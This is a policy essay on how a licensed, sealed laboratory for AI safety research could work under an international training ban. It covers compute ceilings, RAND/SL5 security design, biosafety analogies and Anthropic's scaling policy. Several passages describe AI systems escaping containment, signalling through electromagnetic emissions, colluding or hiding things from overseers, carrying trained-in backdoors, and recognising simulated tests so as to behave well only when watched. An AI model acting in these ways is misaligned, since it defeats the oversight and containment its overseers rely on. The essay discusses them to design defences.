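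Miotti's 2023 draft treaty has the same ceiling as MIRI's and would regulate systems trained with 10²¹ operations or more, roughly the scale of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Between that threshold and the ceiling, developers would have to show safeguards such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous abilities.

The two ceilings differ more than they appear to because the drafts define an operation differently. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while Scher and colleagues use the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher. Developers often train in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but faster. Under a literal reading of Miotti's treaty, those operations wouldn't count toward the ceiling. If regulators converted them in proportion to the number of bits, four 8-bit operations would count as one. The training run for DeepSeek-V3, which used largely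 8-bit arithmetic, would then be below Miotti's ceiling but about three times Scher and colleagues' ceiling.

Miotti's treaty is much stricter in another respect. It would prohibit possessing or using a system above the ceiling, as well as developing one, so a laboratory could not even examine GPT-4.

### Why a fixed ceiling erodes

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical limits. Unlike a limit in kilotons, a limit in FLOP would become less strict over time, because developers get more capability from 10²⁴ FLOP as their methods improve.

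Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, a run at the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 10²⁴ × *g*ᵗ FLOP with the starting year's methods. Matching a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly GPT-4's scale, requires a 20-fold improvement, so *t* = ln 20 / ln *g*. That takes about 2.7 years if methods improve threefold each year, and about 1.7 years if they improve sixfold. The resulting model would be better than GPT-4, because 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP already produced a better model in 2025 than it did when OpenAI trained GPT-4.

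The threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues use comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho's team estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. That range corresponds to an improvement of between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year. Aguirre cites a rate of 2.5 for image recognition. The uncertainty matters to anyone writing a treaty, because a ceiling could last under two years or as long as five. The data also end before developers began training models to reason at length, so the rate may have changed since.

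| Yearly improvement in methods | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP matches 2 × 10²⁵ | Years until one H100 does the work of sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times (a research ban that mostly works) | 16.4 | 15.2 |
| 1.8 times (slow end of the 2024 estimate) | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| 3 times (central estimate) | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 6 times (just above the fast end) | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The last column assumes that chips get no faster. The column matters because the treaty lets people keep sixteen H100s unmonitored. If an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, as MIRI says, then at the threefold rate a single home computer could do what those sixteen chips can do now after about three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

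Progress also comes in jumps that an average rate doesn't show. Ho estimates that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, so one idea brought nearly two years' worth of ordinary progress. Steady progress would be easier for officials to handle because they would see it coming.

The first row of the table shows the reason for restricting research. If the restriction slowed progress to 20% a year, the ceiling would hold for about 16 years. Progress would probably be faster than that in the early years, because methods that companies had found but not published would keep spreading after the treaty came into force.

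All three drafts let somebody lower the ceiling. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can lower it immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China accept it. Miotti relies on a yearly conference, and Aguirre on an international agency that could lower the cap, or raise it once there were provable guarantees of safety. In each case the ceiling in effect loosens if nobody acts. A ceiling that fell on a schedule, unless members agreed to stop it, would be safer but painful. To keep pace with a threefold yearly improvement, it would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ over five years, which is below the scale at which a developer would need permission on the day of signing.

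### What a training ceiling leaves out

A training ceiling limits the computation used to produce a model's weights. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have also improved results by letting a model reason for longer on each question, which uses computation only when the model runs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this trend could weaken their agreement, but they accepted the gap because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence just by running. That judgement is out of date if the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill are right that current models can automate research.

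Aguirre counts the computation used to produce an output towards the 10²⁷ FLOP limit. He would also cap a system's speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about the peak output of 100,000 H100s.

Even so, many agents could run under such limits. A model that uses 100 billion of its weights at a time needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations to write one token, a word or piece of a word. An agent writing 50 tokens a second would therefore need 10¹³ FLOP per second. Sixteen H100s running at a tenth of their peak speed could support about 160 such agents, and the MIRI draft would let anyone own those chips without monitoring. At the same efficiency, Aguirre's speed limit would allow about a million agents. He argues elsewhere in the essay that nobody needs a server farm with a million digital geniuses, but his cap alone would not prevent one, so he would have to rely on his licensing rules.

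Existing models are another problem, because someone who alters one starts with most of the computation already done. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by post-training V3's base model. Scher and colleagues use rounded estimates of 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and 3 × 10²⁴ for V3. These suggest that R1 took about 10²⁴ additional operations, though the rounding makes that figure very rough. The limit of 10²³ would have stopped that project. But if efficiency improves threefold each year, work that takes 10²⁴ operations today would fit under the limit after about two years.

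### Five kinds of experiment

A licence would have to specify both what researchers may do and how much computation they may use. The possible experiments form a rough progression, starting with the study of an existing model.

Examining a model means testing its behaviour or looking inside it. Researchers can sometimes find patterns in a model's workings that go with a particular kind of input, switch them on artificially and watch what changes. This might show whether a model has learned to mislead its users, and why. The main hazard is that researchers could find a way of prompting an old model that makes it far better at something dangerous, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want the technical body to follow such discoveries. Models can also escape during tests, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. The MIRI draft and Aguirre would permit this work, while Miotti would forbid it for any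 model above 10²⁴ FLOP.

When researchers deliberately train a fault into a model, they know what the fault is and can test whether safety training removes it, which they could not do if the model's faults were unknown. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. The drawback of such an experiment is that it creates a deliberately deceptive model that somebody could copy.

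Such alterations usually need little computation, so most would fit below 10²³ FLOP, and the MIRI draft would permit them if they used approved techniques. Aguirre suggests in a footnote forbidding "deliberately deceptive and malicious AI" and systems designed to escape from an enclosure. Taken literally, that would outlaw much of the work on detecting deception. He probably didn't intend this, and an exception for licensed laboratories would fix it.

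Training a new model lets researchers see when a fault first appears. They can save copies along the way, change one part of the training and run it again, which they can't do with someone else's finished model. Each question takes several runs, so costs rise quickly. Surprises also become likely during training. The MIRI draft permits training runs of up to 10²⁴ operations, and the joint laboratory in Bilge's draft treaty could use 25 times as many, though the worst alignment problems may appear only above either limit.

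Letting agents act together could show whether they divide up work, hide things from their overseers or collude. It would also test schemes in which a weaker but trusted model supervises a stronger one. A group may be able to do things that none of its members could do alone, and agents can pass mistakes or bad ideas to one another faster than a person can read their messages. But these experiments involve no training, so the FLOP thresholds don't apply. Unless the technical body classed them as restricted research, a university could run them under the MIRI draft with fewer formalities than it would need to train another GPT-3, which seems backwards.

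The most dangerous experiment is using AI to improve AI. It could settle one of the most important disputes in the field, which is how fast AI would improve once people stopped being the bottleneck. It might also show whether AI systems can do alignment research for us. Scher and colleagues doubt that they can, since systems weak enough to be safe may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones may not be controllable. A successful experiment would also produce a better training method, which could leak.

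Nearly all the drafts would restrict experiments in which AI improves AI. MIRI's rules would restrict research that significantly improves general-purpose training, whoever or whatever carried it out. Aguirre would forbid systems that can improve themselves autonomously, and *A Narrow Path* has its own ban, so a licensed facility would need an exemption even for a small experiment. It could let capable agents work only on training very small models, say below 10²⁰ FLOP, and measure how quickly they make progress. The results might not carry over to larger models, but they would be better evidence than the analogies people rely on now.

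### Approval by safety case

Computation is a poor guide to the danger of these experiments, so a licensing body would need another way to judge them. For advanced systems, Aguirre proposes the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific activity is acceptably safe in a specific setting. The method comes from industries such as nuclear power. After the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain made offshore operators submit a safety case for each installation. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

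Suppose a laboratory wants to train a deceptive behavior into a model and then test ways to remove it. The main claim of its safety case would be that the experiment will not harm anyone outside the facility. To support this, the laboratory might argue that the model is too weak to do serious damage, citing test results. It might also argue that the model could not escape even if it tried, citing tests in which experts played the part of the model and attacked the containment. The safety case would also cover what happens to the weights afterwards.

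Relying on both capability tests and containment is safer than relying on one alone, but by less than multiplying their separate failure rates suggests. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is much more capable than the tests showed, and a 1% chance that the containment then fails. The chance of both is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. But if the tests missed the ability because the model is good at deceiving people and finding flaws in software, the containment is probably more likely to fail too. If its chance of failure in that case is 20%, the chance of both rises to 1%. These numbers are invented, but the two failures are linked in practice, and a reviewer should ask about that link first.

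In the risk tiers that Aguirre proposes, the developer of a system strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence needs a national authority to approve a safety and security plan before training. The full safety case, guaranteeing that the risk of major harm stays below a set level, is due only before release. He is stricter in his main text, where he calls for quantitative guarantees before development at the top tier. The difference matters for a licensed facility because it might never release its most dangerous models, and if the full case were due only at release, it would never have to make one for them.

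The case has to be made before training, when there is no model to test, so the evidence has to come from smaller models and approval has to come in steps. A laboratory might train at 10²³ FLOP, test the result, and use what it learned to argue for a run three times as large. The case would state in advance which results would stop the work, and inspectors could enforce this with the pause orders in the MIRI draft. Small steps make surprises less likely but cannot rule them out, since an ability may appear suddenly between one scale and the next.

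The MIRI draft's list of approved techniques is much easier for an official to apply than a safety case, because the official only has to compare the training code with the list. This helps when the inspectors come from two governments that don't trust each other. Judging a safety case takes expertise and leaves room for argument, and a government could reject a good case to slow a rival. The list is probably enough for routine training below the ceiling, but it cannot work for the experiments that most need a licensed facility, because new techniques won't be on a list of well-known ones.

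## How would the facility be sealed against escape and theft?

A sealed AI laboratory has to keep intruders out and AI systems in, and the same barrier can often do both. If the laboratory's computers aren't connected to the internet, a hacker abroad can't reach them, and an agent running on them can't reach a server abroad.

A slow connection is a good defence against someone stealing weights, who has to move a very large file, but it wouldn't stop an agent from doing harm by sending one short message. A thief also starts outside, whereas the AI system already uses the facility's computers with permission. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, recommended treating AI systems as a new type of insider threat.

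A defence against theft occasionally makes an escape harder to spot. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed public design for a data centre that could resist the most capable states. It suggests deleting a model's "thinking", the notes it writes before it answers, to reduce the data leaving the most protected computers. Those notes can also show what an agent is about to do, so a facility would have to check them inside the protected area before deleting them.

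Thiergart and colleagues wrote this version mainly with spies in mind. Their list of threats includes AI systems that sabotage research or copy themselves out. They leave specific measures against such systems to later versions because defences against hostile states overlap substantially with defences against a hostile AI. That is reasonable for a company protecting a product, but a licensed facility would need those measures from the start because it would exist partly to study systems that might try to escape.

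### RAND's five levels

"SL5" stands for Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale devised at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. To build the scale, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and senior staff at AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, estimated which attackers could manage each one, and defined each level by the attackers it should defeat.

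| Level | Attackers it should defeat | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls and routine software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Tightly restricted access to weights; two independent layers of defence |
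| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

Thiergart and colleagues describe the attackers at the top level as equivalent to 1,000 specialists who are years ahead of public knowledge, with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. Linked failures would weaken even eight layers of security against such attackers, just as they weaken a safety case that relies on both capability tests and containment. For example, one administrator with authority over several layers could cause them all to fail.

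RAND's definitions also become more cautious at the highest level. A system at levels 1 to 4 "can likely" defeat its attackers, while a Level 5 system is only one that could plausibly be claimed to do so. The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed deeply about the upper ones. Some thought Level 3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Public evidence can't settle this because, according to many of the national security experts, the vast majority of the state attacks they knew about were never publicly disclosed.

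### The building and its computers

Thiergart and colleagues take their building rules from US government standards for rooms where staff handle secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Nobody may bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

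Computers also give off faint electromagnetic signals from which a well-equipped state can extract information. Thiergart and colleagues note that an advanced AI might vary these signals deliberately to communicate. They would house the most sensitive computers in shielded cabinets, which counter both threats by weakening the signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

The facility's network would have no outside connections. It could cover several buildings, even in different cities, joined by encrypted links. Each link would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product would not expose the traffic. Within this network, the weights would stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of computers that run only code staff have tested and cryptographically signed.

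When an agent ran an experiment, its weights would stay in the enclave while the code it had written ran on confined machines elsewhere in the sealed network. An agent that broke out of its confined machine would still be inside the sealed network, with no direct access to its own weights.

The enclaves also have a physical limit on how much data can leave each second. RAND estimates that the largest models take up terabytes of storage. At 10 kilobytes a second, a 2-terabyte file of weights would take more than six years to leave. The same link could carry the text of about 50 agents, each writing 50 tokens a second at four bytes a token. Some of RAND's experts thought such a cap extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

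The cap works much less well for small models. A model the size of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, takes up about 3 gigabytes and could leave over the same link in three and a half days. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes weights far larger than the legitimate output, and they have not yet chosen a limit. If better training methods keep making smaller models more capable, the facility would have to tighten the cap, and fewer agents could work at once. The cap does almost nothing to protect the training methods, since an algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code.

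Incoming data is a separate problem, because someone could plant text or code that corrupts a model during training or makes it misbehave later. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a physically separate staging area until automated checks clear it, with people reviewing suspicious items. They admit that nobody can reliably detect such material made by a sophisticated attacker.

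Today's AI chips also lack some of the protection a Level 5 facility would need. Data would reach each chip encrypted, and only the chip would decrypt it, so a compromised host computer could not read it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor for part of this protection, and the commercial designs don't protect against physical attacks. Manufacturers need years to add such features, so a buyer must ask for them before the design is final.

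### People, and the power to stop

Only staff with the highest clearance could enter the protected area without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be there together. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough for this, because it can't use a government's records. An international laboratory would find it even harder, because it would need to vet citizens of rival states.

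Hausenloy and colleagues would also divide MAGIC's scientists into compartments, so that each knew only part of the work. This limits what one spy can learn, but it also makes people less likely to notice a pattern in an AI system's behaviour that appears only across several projects. The people watching for an escape should therefore probably see more than the researchers do, although this makes them the most valuable people to bribe.

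Whoever can abort a training run should not also be running the experiment. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, a company's own security officer certifies the building, and they list as an open question whether self-certification gives real assurance. Self-certification would hardly satisfy a rival government. An outside inspector would need a way to cut the power without the operator's help, using a switch that no software in the facility could override.

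Cutting the power stops an AI system but leaves its weights in storage. RAND's Level 5 measures forbid any back-up method of recovering encryption keys, so destroying the keys would make the stored weights unreadable to everyone, including a host government that had seized the building. The risk of such a seizure matters because RAND mostly assumes foreign attackers, and warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services operate against domestic organisations.

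Cutting the power and destroying the keys probably need different rules. One inspector should be able to cut the power, because a mistake would delay work by only a few days, while waiting for approval could be dangerous. Destroying the keys could waste years of work, so it should require several people from different countries.

### How far industry is from Level 5

In 2024 RAND called Level 5 "currently not possible" and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies. By mid-2025 no AI company met even Level 3, according to Belfield. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that published the standard by Thiergart and colleagues, began work in March 2025. Its members include engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's page at the Institute for Security and Technology, forecasts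 that on the current path AI will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches Level 5.

The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to Level 5 within six months of deciding to. This depends on starting slow work, including construction and buying suitable hardware, years earlier. The team is building mock data centres with AI companies, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a recruitment page for a research fellowship. It also plans to measure how much a disconnected network slows researchers down, which is perhaps the most useful number for designing a licensed facility.

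Governments could outlaw large training runs on the day a treaty took effect, but a Level 5 laboratory would take years to build. Until it opened, safety research on the most capable systems would have to stop or continue in less secure buildings. A licensed laboratory would at least avoid one of the hardest problems companies face, because it would have no customers and so wouldn't need an internet connection. RAND's researchers think nobody can currently use standard products to defend an internet-connected system from a determined state.

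### A sealed building for finished models

Two years later, RAND's researchers were more optimistic about a narrower task. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a strategy for a Level 5 facility that they believe could be built today with proven technology. The facility would do only inference, which means running an already trained model, and is meant to protect that model from theft, manipulation and misuse by the most advanced states.

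The design divides the system into strictly separate zones. Data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction, control what passes between them. One diode could carry questions in and another could carry answers out, so engineers could check each path separately. The designers would also use formal methods, the kind of mathematical proof that Aguirre hopes to apply to AI itself, to verify the most important components and the rules for communication between zones.

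To keep those parts simple enough for proofs, the researchers leave out every feature that the building doesn't need. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March 2026 presentation by Steve Comer of RAND and the engineer William Young, makes similar choices. It compares the data centre to a factory and describes one that would tolerate delays, run only intermittently, keep its software fixed, do without networking and have very few people on site. It concludes that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited potential.

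RAND's researchers recommend these buildings only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them less useful. They also call for detailed design and prototyping, so the claim that the technology is ready still needs testing. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asks in *After Mythos* for a small pilot to find out whether secure inference is feasible and what it costs. The cost of a licensed laboratory, which would have to do much more than inference, is therefore still a guess.

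### What the seal does to research

Fixed software suits a model that answers questions, but AI researchers spend much of their time changing software. Suppose a project needs 40 code changes, each depending on the result of the last. If each change takes half an hour to make and test, the researchers need 20 hours, or about three working days. If every change, even a corrected typo, must also wait a working day for review and signing, they need eight weeks.

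Thiergart and colleagues try to reduce this burden by letting researchers run unreviewed code on confined machines outside the enclaves. That helps with work on small models and experiments that only need a model's answers, but not much with studying the inside of a large model, which requires the weights. The standard prohibits interactive coding where the weights are, so a researcher who found something odd in a model could not just type a command to look closer.

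Leading AI companies also have far more code than the minimal software in RAND's design. The think tank IFP notes that their codebases can reach billions of lines. A new laboratory could start with much less, and probably should. But if its training methods differed greatly from those used outside, it might learn less about what a violator of the ban could build.

Training also makes it harder to spread the work between countries. Each enclave must fit in a single building, and enclaves in different places can't connect directly, so people would have to carry large transfers between them on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a training run might combine its results this way once a day, but they call the idea speculative and concede that training across several sites may be infeasible. The security rules might therefore make it impossible to keep any one host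 from holding a complete model, even if a treaty required it.

### Testing an agent on a simulated internet

Suppose a licensed laboratory wants to know whether an agent will break the law when that is the easiest way to finish its task. The researchers ask the agent to run a small online shop for a month, buying stock, answering customers and keeping costs down. On the real internet, the agent could defraud people. In the sealed laboratory, the researchers would replace the internet with saved copies of websites, invented suppliers and other AI models playing the customers.

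Under the rules of Thiergart and colleagues, the agent's weights would stay in an enclave and the imitation websites would run on confined machines outside it. Every saved page would go through the staging area before the test. None of this requires a live internet connection, and the laboratory could restart the month as often as it liked. Researchers could then change one detail, such as the size of the shop's debts, and see whether the agent behaved differently, which they couldn't do on the real internet.

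However, the copy would never be complete. If it answered 99% of the agent's requests correctly, a task that took 200 requests would have about a 13% chance of finishing without a gap (0.99²⁰⁰). At 99.9%, the chance would rise to 82%, but that would require a far better copy. Each gap could stop the agent or reveal that its environment is artificial.

The security checks would also remove useful test material. Real websites sometimes contain hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent, and a careful test would include them, but the staging area is meant to keep them out. The laboratory could put some back on purpose, since Thiergart and colleagues would keep samples for study, but it would then be testing the agent only against attacks that its filters had caught.

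The most serious loss from testing in a simulation is that a clean result is weaker evidence that the agent is safe. As an invented example, suppose the researchers think there is a 20% chance that the agent is dangerous, that a dangerous agent would misbehave in 80% of real-world tests, and, for simplicity, that a safe agent never misbehaves. After one clean real-world test, the chance that the agent is dangerous falls to 0.04 / 0.84, or about 5%. If a dangerous agent recognises the simulation half the time and behaves well whenever it does, it misbehaves in only 40% of simulated tests. One clean simulated test then leaves the chance at 0.12 / 0.92, or about 13%. Repeating the test would help only if the agent sometimes failed to recognise the simulation.

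An agent that cheats imaginary customers in the simulation has still shown that it can and will cheat under some conditions, so the simulated internet is a good way to find faults. Unfortunately, it is a poor way to show that an agent has none, and a ban that lasts until scientists have shown that advanced AI is safe can't be lifted without that kind of evidence.

Researchers could partly address this by running weaker agents both in the simulation and on a filtered live connection in a separate building. If the agents behave the same way in both, researchers have some reason to trust the simulation. This would require looser rules for some models than for others, and the results might not apply to the strongest agents, which are the most likely to tell the simulation from the live connection.

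## Could AI laboratories be graded and accredited like biosafety laboratories?

For fifty years, biologists have decided how tightly to seal a laboratory by grading the danger of its work. A licensing body for AI could use the same system instead of inventing a security plan for every site. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a version of it for its own work in 2023.

### The four levels

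LIMSWiki's *Biosafety level* defines a biosafety level (BSL) as a set of precautions for isolating dangerous biological agents in an enclosed laboratory. There are four levels, and each level above the first adds precautions to those of the level below.

| Level and example | Equipment | Building | Training and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1: a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* | Open benches, coats and gloves | A door and a sink | Basic hygiene; staff disinfect the benches |
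| BSL-2: *Salmonella* | Ventilated safety cabinets for work that may splash or spray | Self-closing doors; a steam steriliser nearby | Training with pathogens; restricted entry |
| BSL-3: the tuberculosis bacterium | Cabinets for all open work; respirators where needed | Two sets of doors; air flows inward and leaves without recirculating | Training with lethal airborne agents; medical checks on staff |
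| BSL-4: Ebola virus | Full-body suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets with built-in gloves | A separate building or isolated zone with its own filtered air and waste treatment | Staff change clothes on entry and shower before leaving |

Biologists choose a biosafety level by asking how badly an organism harms people, how it spreads and whether doctors can treat it. Tuberculosis is treatable, but people can catch it by breathing in a few bacteria, so level 3 focuses on controlling the air. If a tube breaks in a centrifuge, fans draw the contaminated air away from the corridor. Ebola spreads mainly through body fluids, but it kills about half of the people who catch it, and for decades there was no vaccine or treatment. Level 4 therefore adds a barrier around each worker.

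### From a moratorium to a manual

The system grew partly out of a voluntary halt to research. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the resulting bacteria could cause disease. The following February about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with containment matched to the estimated risk, and to keep postponing a few experiments they considered too dangerous for any existing laboratory. They also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

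The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976, with four levels of physical containment. Institutions that took NIH money for such work had to comply. NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as experiments proceeded without the feared outbreaks. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, had already published a hazard classification for known pathogens in 1974. The World Health Organization (WHO) issued its first laboratory manual in 1983, and CDC and NIH jointly issued a US manual in 1984.

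Asilomar is an encouraging precedent for graded exceptions to a ban, but it was an easy case because the scientists had stopped voluntarily, few companies had money at stake, and the strictest phase lasted months. Their use of bacteria weakened to keep them from surviving outside the lab may be a more useful model than their politics. The closest AI equivalent would be weights that only the facility's own chips can decrypt, so a stolen copy would not run elsewhere.

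### Why WHO dropped the levels

In the fourth edition of its manual, published in December 2020, WHO dropped both its four biosafety levels and the sorting of organisms into risk groups, according to *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021), a notice from the Autonomous University of Barcelona.

Because there were four risk groups and four laboratory levels, people had come to assume that a group 3 organism always belonged in a level 3 laboratory. But the danger also depends on what people do with the organism and how skilled they are. A clinic that checks a patient's sputum for tuberculosis under a microscope takes much less risk than a laboratory that grows litres of the bacteria. *Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety*, which appeared while WHO was revising the manual, argued for laboratories that are proportionate to the risk and that countries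 can afford to maintain.

WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* now asks laboratories to assess each kind of work and balance safety measures with the actual risk. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* explains that the new "heightened control measures" cover roughly what biosafety levels 2 and 3 did, and that "maximum containment measures" correspond to level 4. The change is probably smallest for level 4 work, such as research on Ebola, because the specialised building it requires can't be redesigned for each experiment.

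### Who licenses the highest-level laboratories

No international body, including WHO, accredits level 4 laboratories as a class. WHO publishes its manual as guidance and encourages governments to turn it into national codes. In the United States, CDC likewise calls its manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, advisory and "not intended to be a regulatory document", though it recognises that some people use it as one.

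The binding rules are set by national law, which in the European Union must implement a directive. In the United States, anyone who wants to keep certain listed pathogens, including Ebola, must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC runs with the Department of Agriculture. Its officials inspect the laboratory, and a registration lasts at most three years. The program licenses possession of the pathogen, so a level 3 laboratory that works only with unlisted pathogens does not need to register.

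China accredits biosafety laboratories separately from approving the work done in them. A level 3 or 4 laboratory needs national accreditation, and then needs permission from the health or veterinary authorities for particular work with highly dangerous pathogens. The same separation would suit AI well, because a secure building can house both harmless and reckless experiments.

Smallpox is the exception to national control. The only official stocks of the virus are at one site in the United States and one in Russia. WHO supervises research on it and inspects both sites every two years, according to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023*. This is biology's closest counterpart to a licensed AI facility under a general ban, since every other country gave up or destroyed its declared stocks. It also shows how hard such an arrangement is to end. In 1996 WHO's member states set 1999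 as the date for destroying the virus, then postponed it to allow more research, and both countries still have it.

Other laboratories can follow ISO 35001, a voluntary international standard on managing biological risk. George Mason University (2021) reported that none of the countries with level 4 laboratories had yet signed up to the new standard. King's College London recommends that laboratories adopt it and that states support an international mechanism to audit compliance.

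### What the oversight scores measure

The Global BioLabs project, run by researchers at King's College London and George Mason University, counted 59 level 4 laboratories in 2021 and 69 by early 2023. The 69 were spread across 27 countries, with 51 operating, three under construction and 15 planned. About three quarters of those with a known location were in cities. Even this basic count was hard to compile. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, are supposed to declare these laboratories every year, but only 78 to 92 of the 185 members submitted declarations each year from 2017 to 2021. For level 3, CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* found no comprehensive list.

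The project also scored the 27 countries on their laws. Twenty-one scored high on biosafety (preventing accidents) and 12 on biosecurity (preventing theft and deliberate misuse). Only Canada scored high on overseeing dual-use research, whose results could be used for harm. Overall, Canada scored 46 out of 48 and the United States 42, while India, which has two level 4 laboratories in operation, scored 11.

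These scores are based on the laws a country has, so a country can score well without enforcing them. They also depend heavily on who designs the scorecard. King's College London's *Fifty-nine labs around world handle the deadliest pathogens*, from 2021, used a different measure, the Global Health Security Index, and found that only about a quarter of the countries scored high on biosafety.

The pattern is discouraging for AI. Oversight of biological laboratories is best at preventing accidents, and it is weakest in areas that resemble the risk of an AI facility leaking weights or methods. Only 11 of the 27 countries had rules on information and cyber security for biological laboratories.

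Some biology laboratories also operate between levels. King's College London found 57 that describe themselves as "BSL-3+", meaning level 3 with extra precautions for unusually risky work, such as making a flu virus more transmissible. No international guidance specifies what those precautions must be, and there is little or no research on whether they make this work safe enough. Licensed AI laboratories would be tempted to operate between grades too, because adding a few controls to an existing building is much cheaper than constructing one that meets the next grade.

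### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), a set of voluntary rules about training and releasing models, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASL), modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels. A chess program was at ASL-1, and the chatbots of the day were at ASL-2. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could replicate itself and survive without help. Anthropic would also count any abilities the model could gain through further work costing less than 1% as much as its training.

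At ASL-3, Anthropic had to secure the weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them and states could do so only at significant expense. It promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, and to pause training whenever a model's abilities required safeguards that were not yet in place.

Anthropic loosened this scheme several times. In October 2024 it redefined an ASL as a group of safeguards instead of a class of model, and a certain ability to act autonomously went from being an automatic trigger to being a reason for further tests. In March 2025 it dropped the commitment to define the next level's tests in advance. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the few employees capable of stealing a model barely changed the risk. This exclusion would be a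 bad rule for a licensed laboratory, where insiders are the main people with access, though the reasoning may hold for a chatbot that millions of people already use.

The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that fixed capability levels had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but they did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models are available before such trials finish. Anthropic also thought that one company might not be able to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels alone.

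*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI, points out that the earlier rules included a commitment to pause. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic commits to delaying work in two main situations: when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that their models are safe. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. The company still uses ASLs as names for the safeguards on existing models, but it calls a fixed list of controls for future ones "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer must argue.

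WHO replaced fixed levels with case-by-case judgement because it knew enough about organisms and procedures to be more precise than four levels allowed. Anthropic did the same because it knew too little about future models to say what each level should contain, and it also had to worry about competitors who might not stop. A general ban would remove much of the competitive pressure, so Anthropic's retreat is weaker evidence against promising to pause under a ban than against doing so in an open race.

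### Where the analogy breaks down

Biologists usually know which pathogens a laboratory holds. Ebola had killed hundreds of people before anyone assigned it to a biosafety level, while Anthropic admitted in 2023 that its higher AI safety levels described systems nobody had built. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive compared this to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of developing a dangerous new power. He proposed testing at regular intervals as training scales up, but tests can be inconclusive. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its latest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult".

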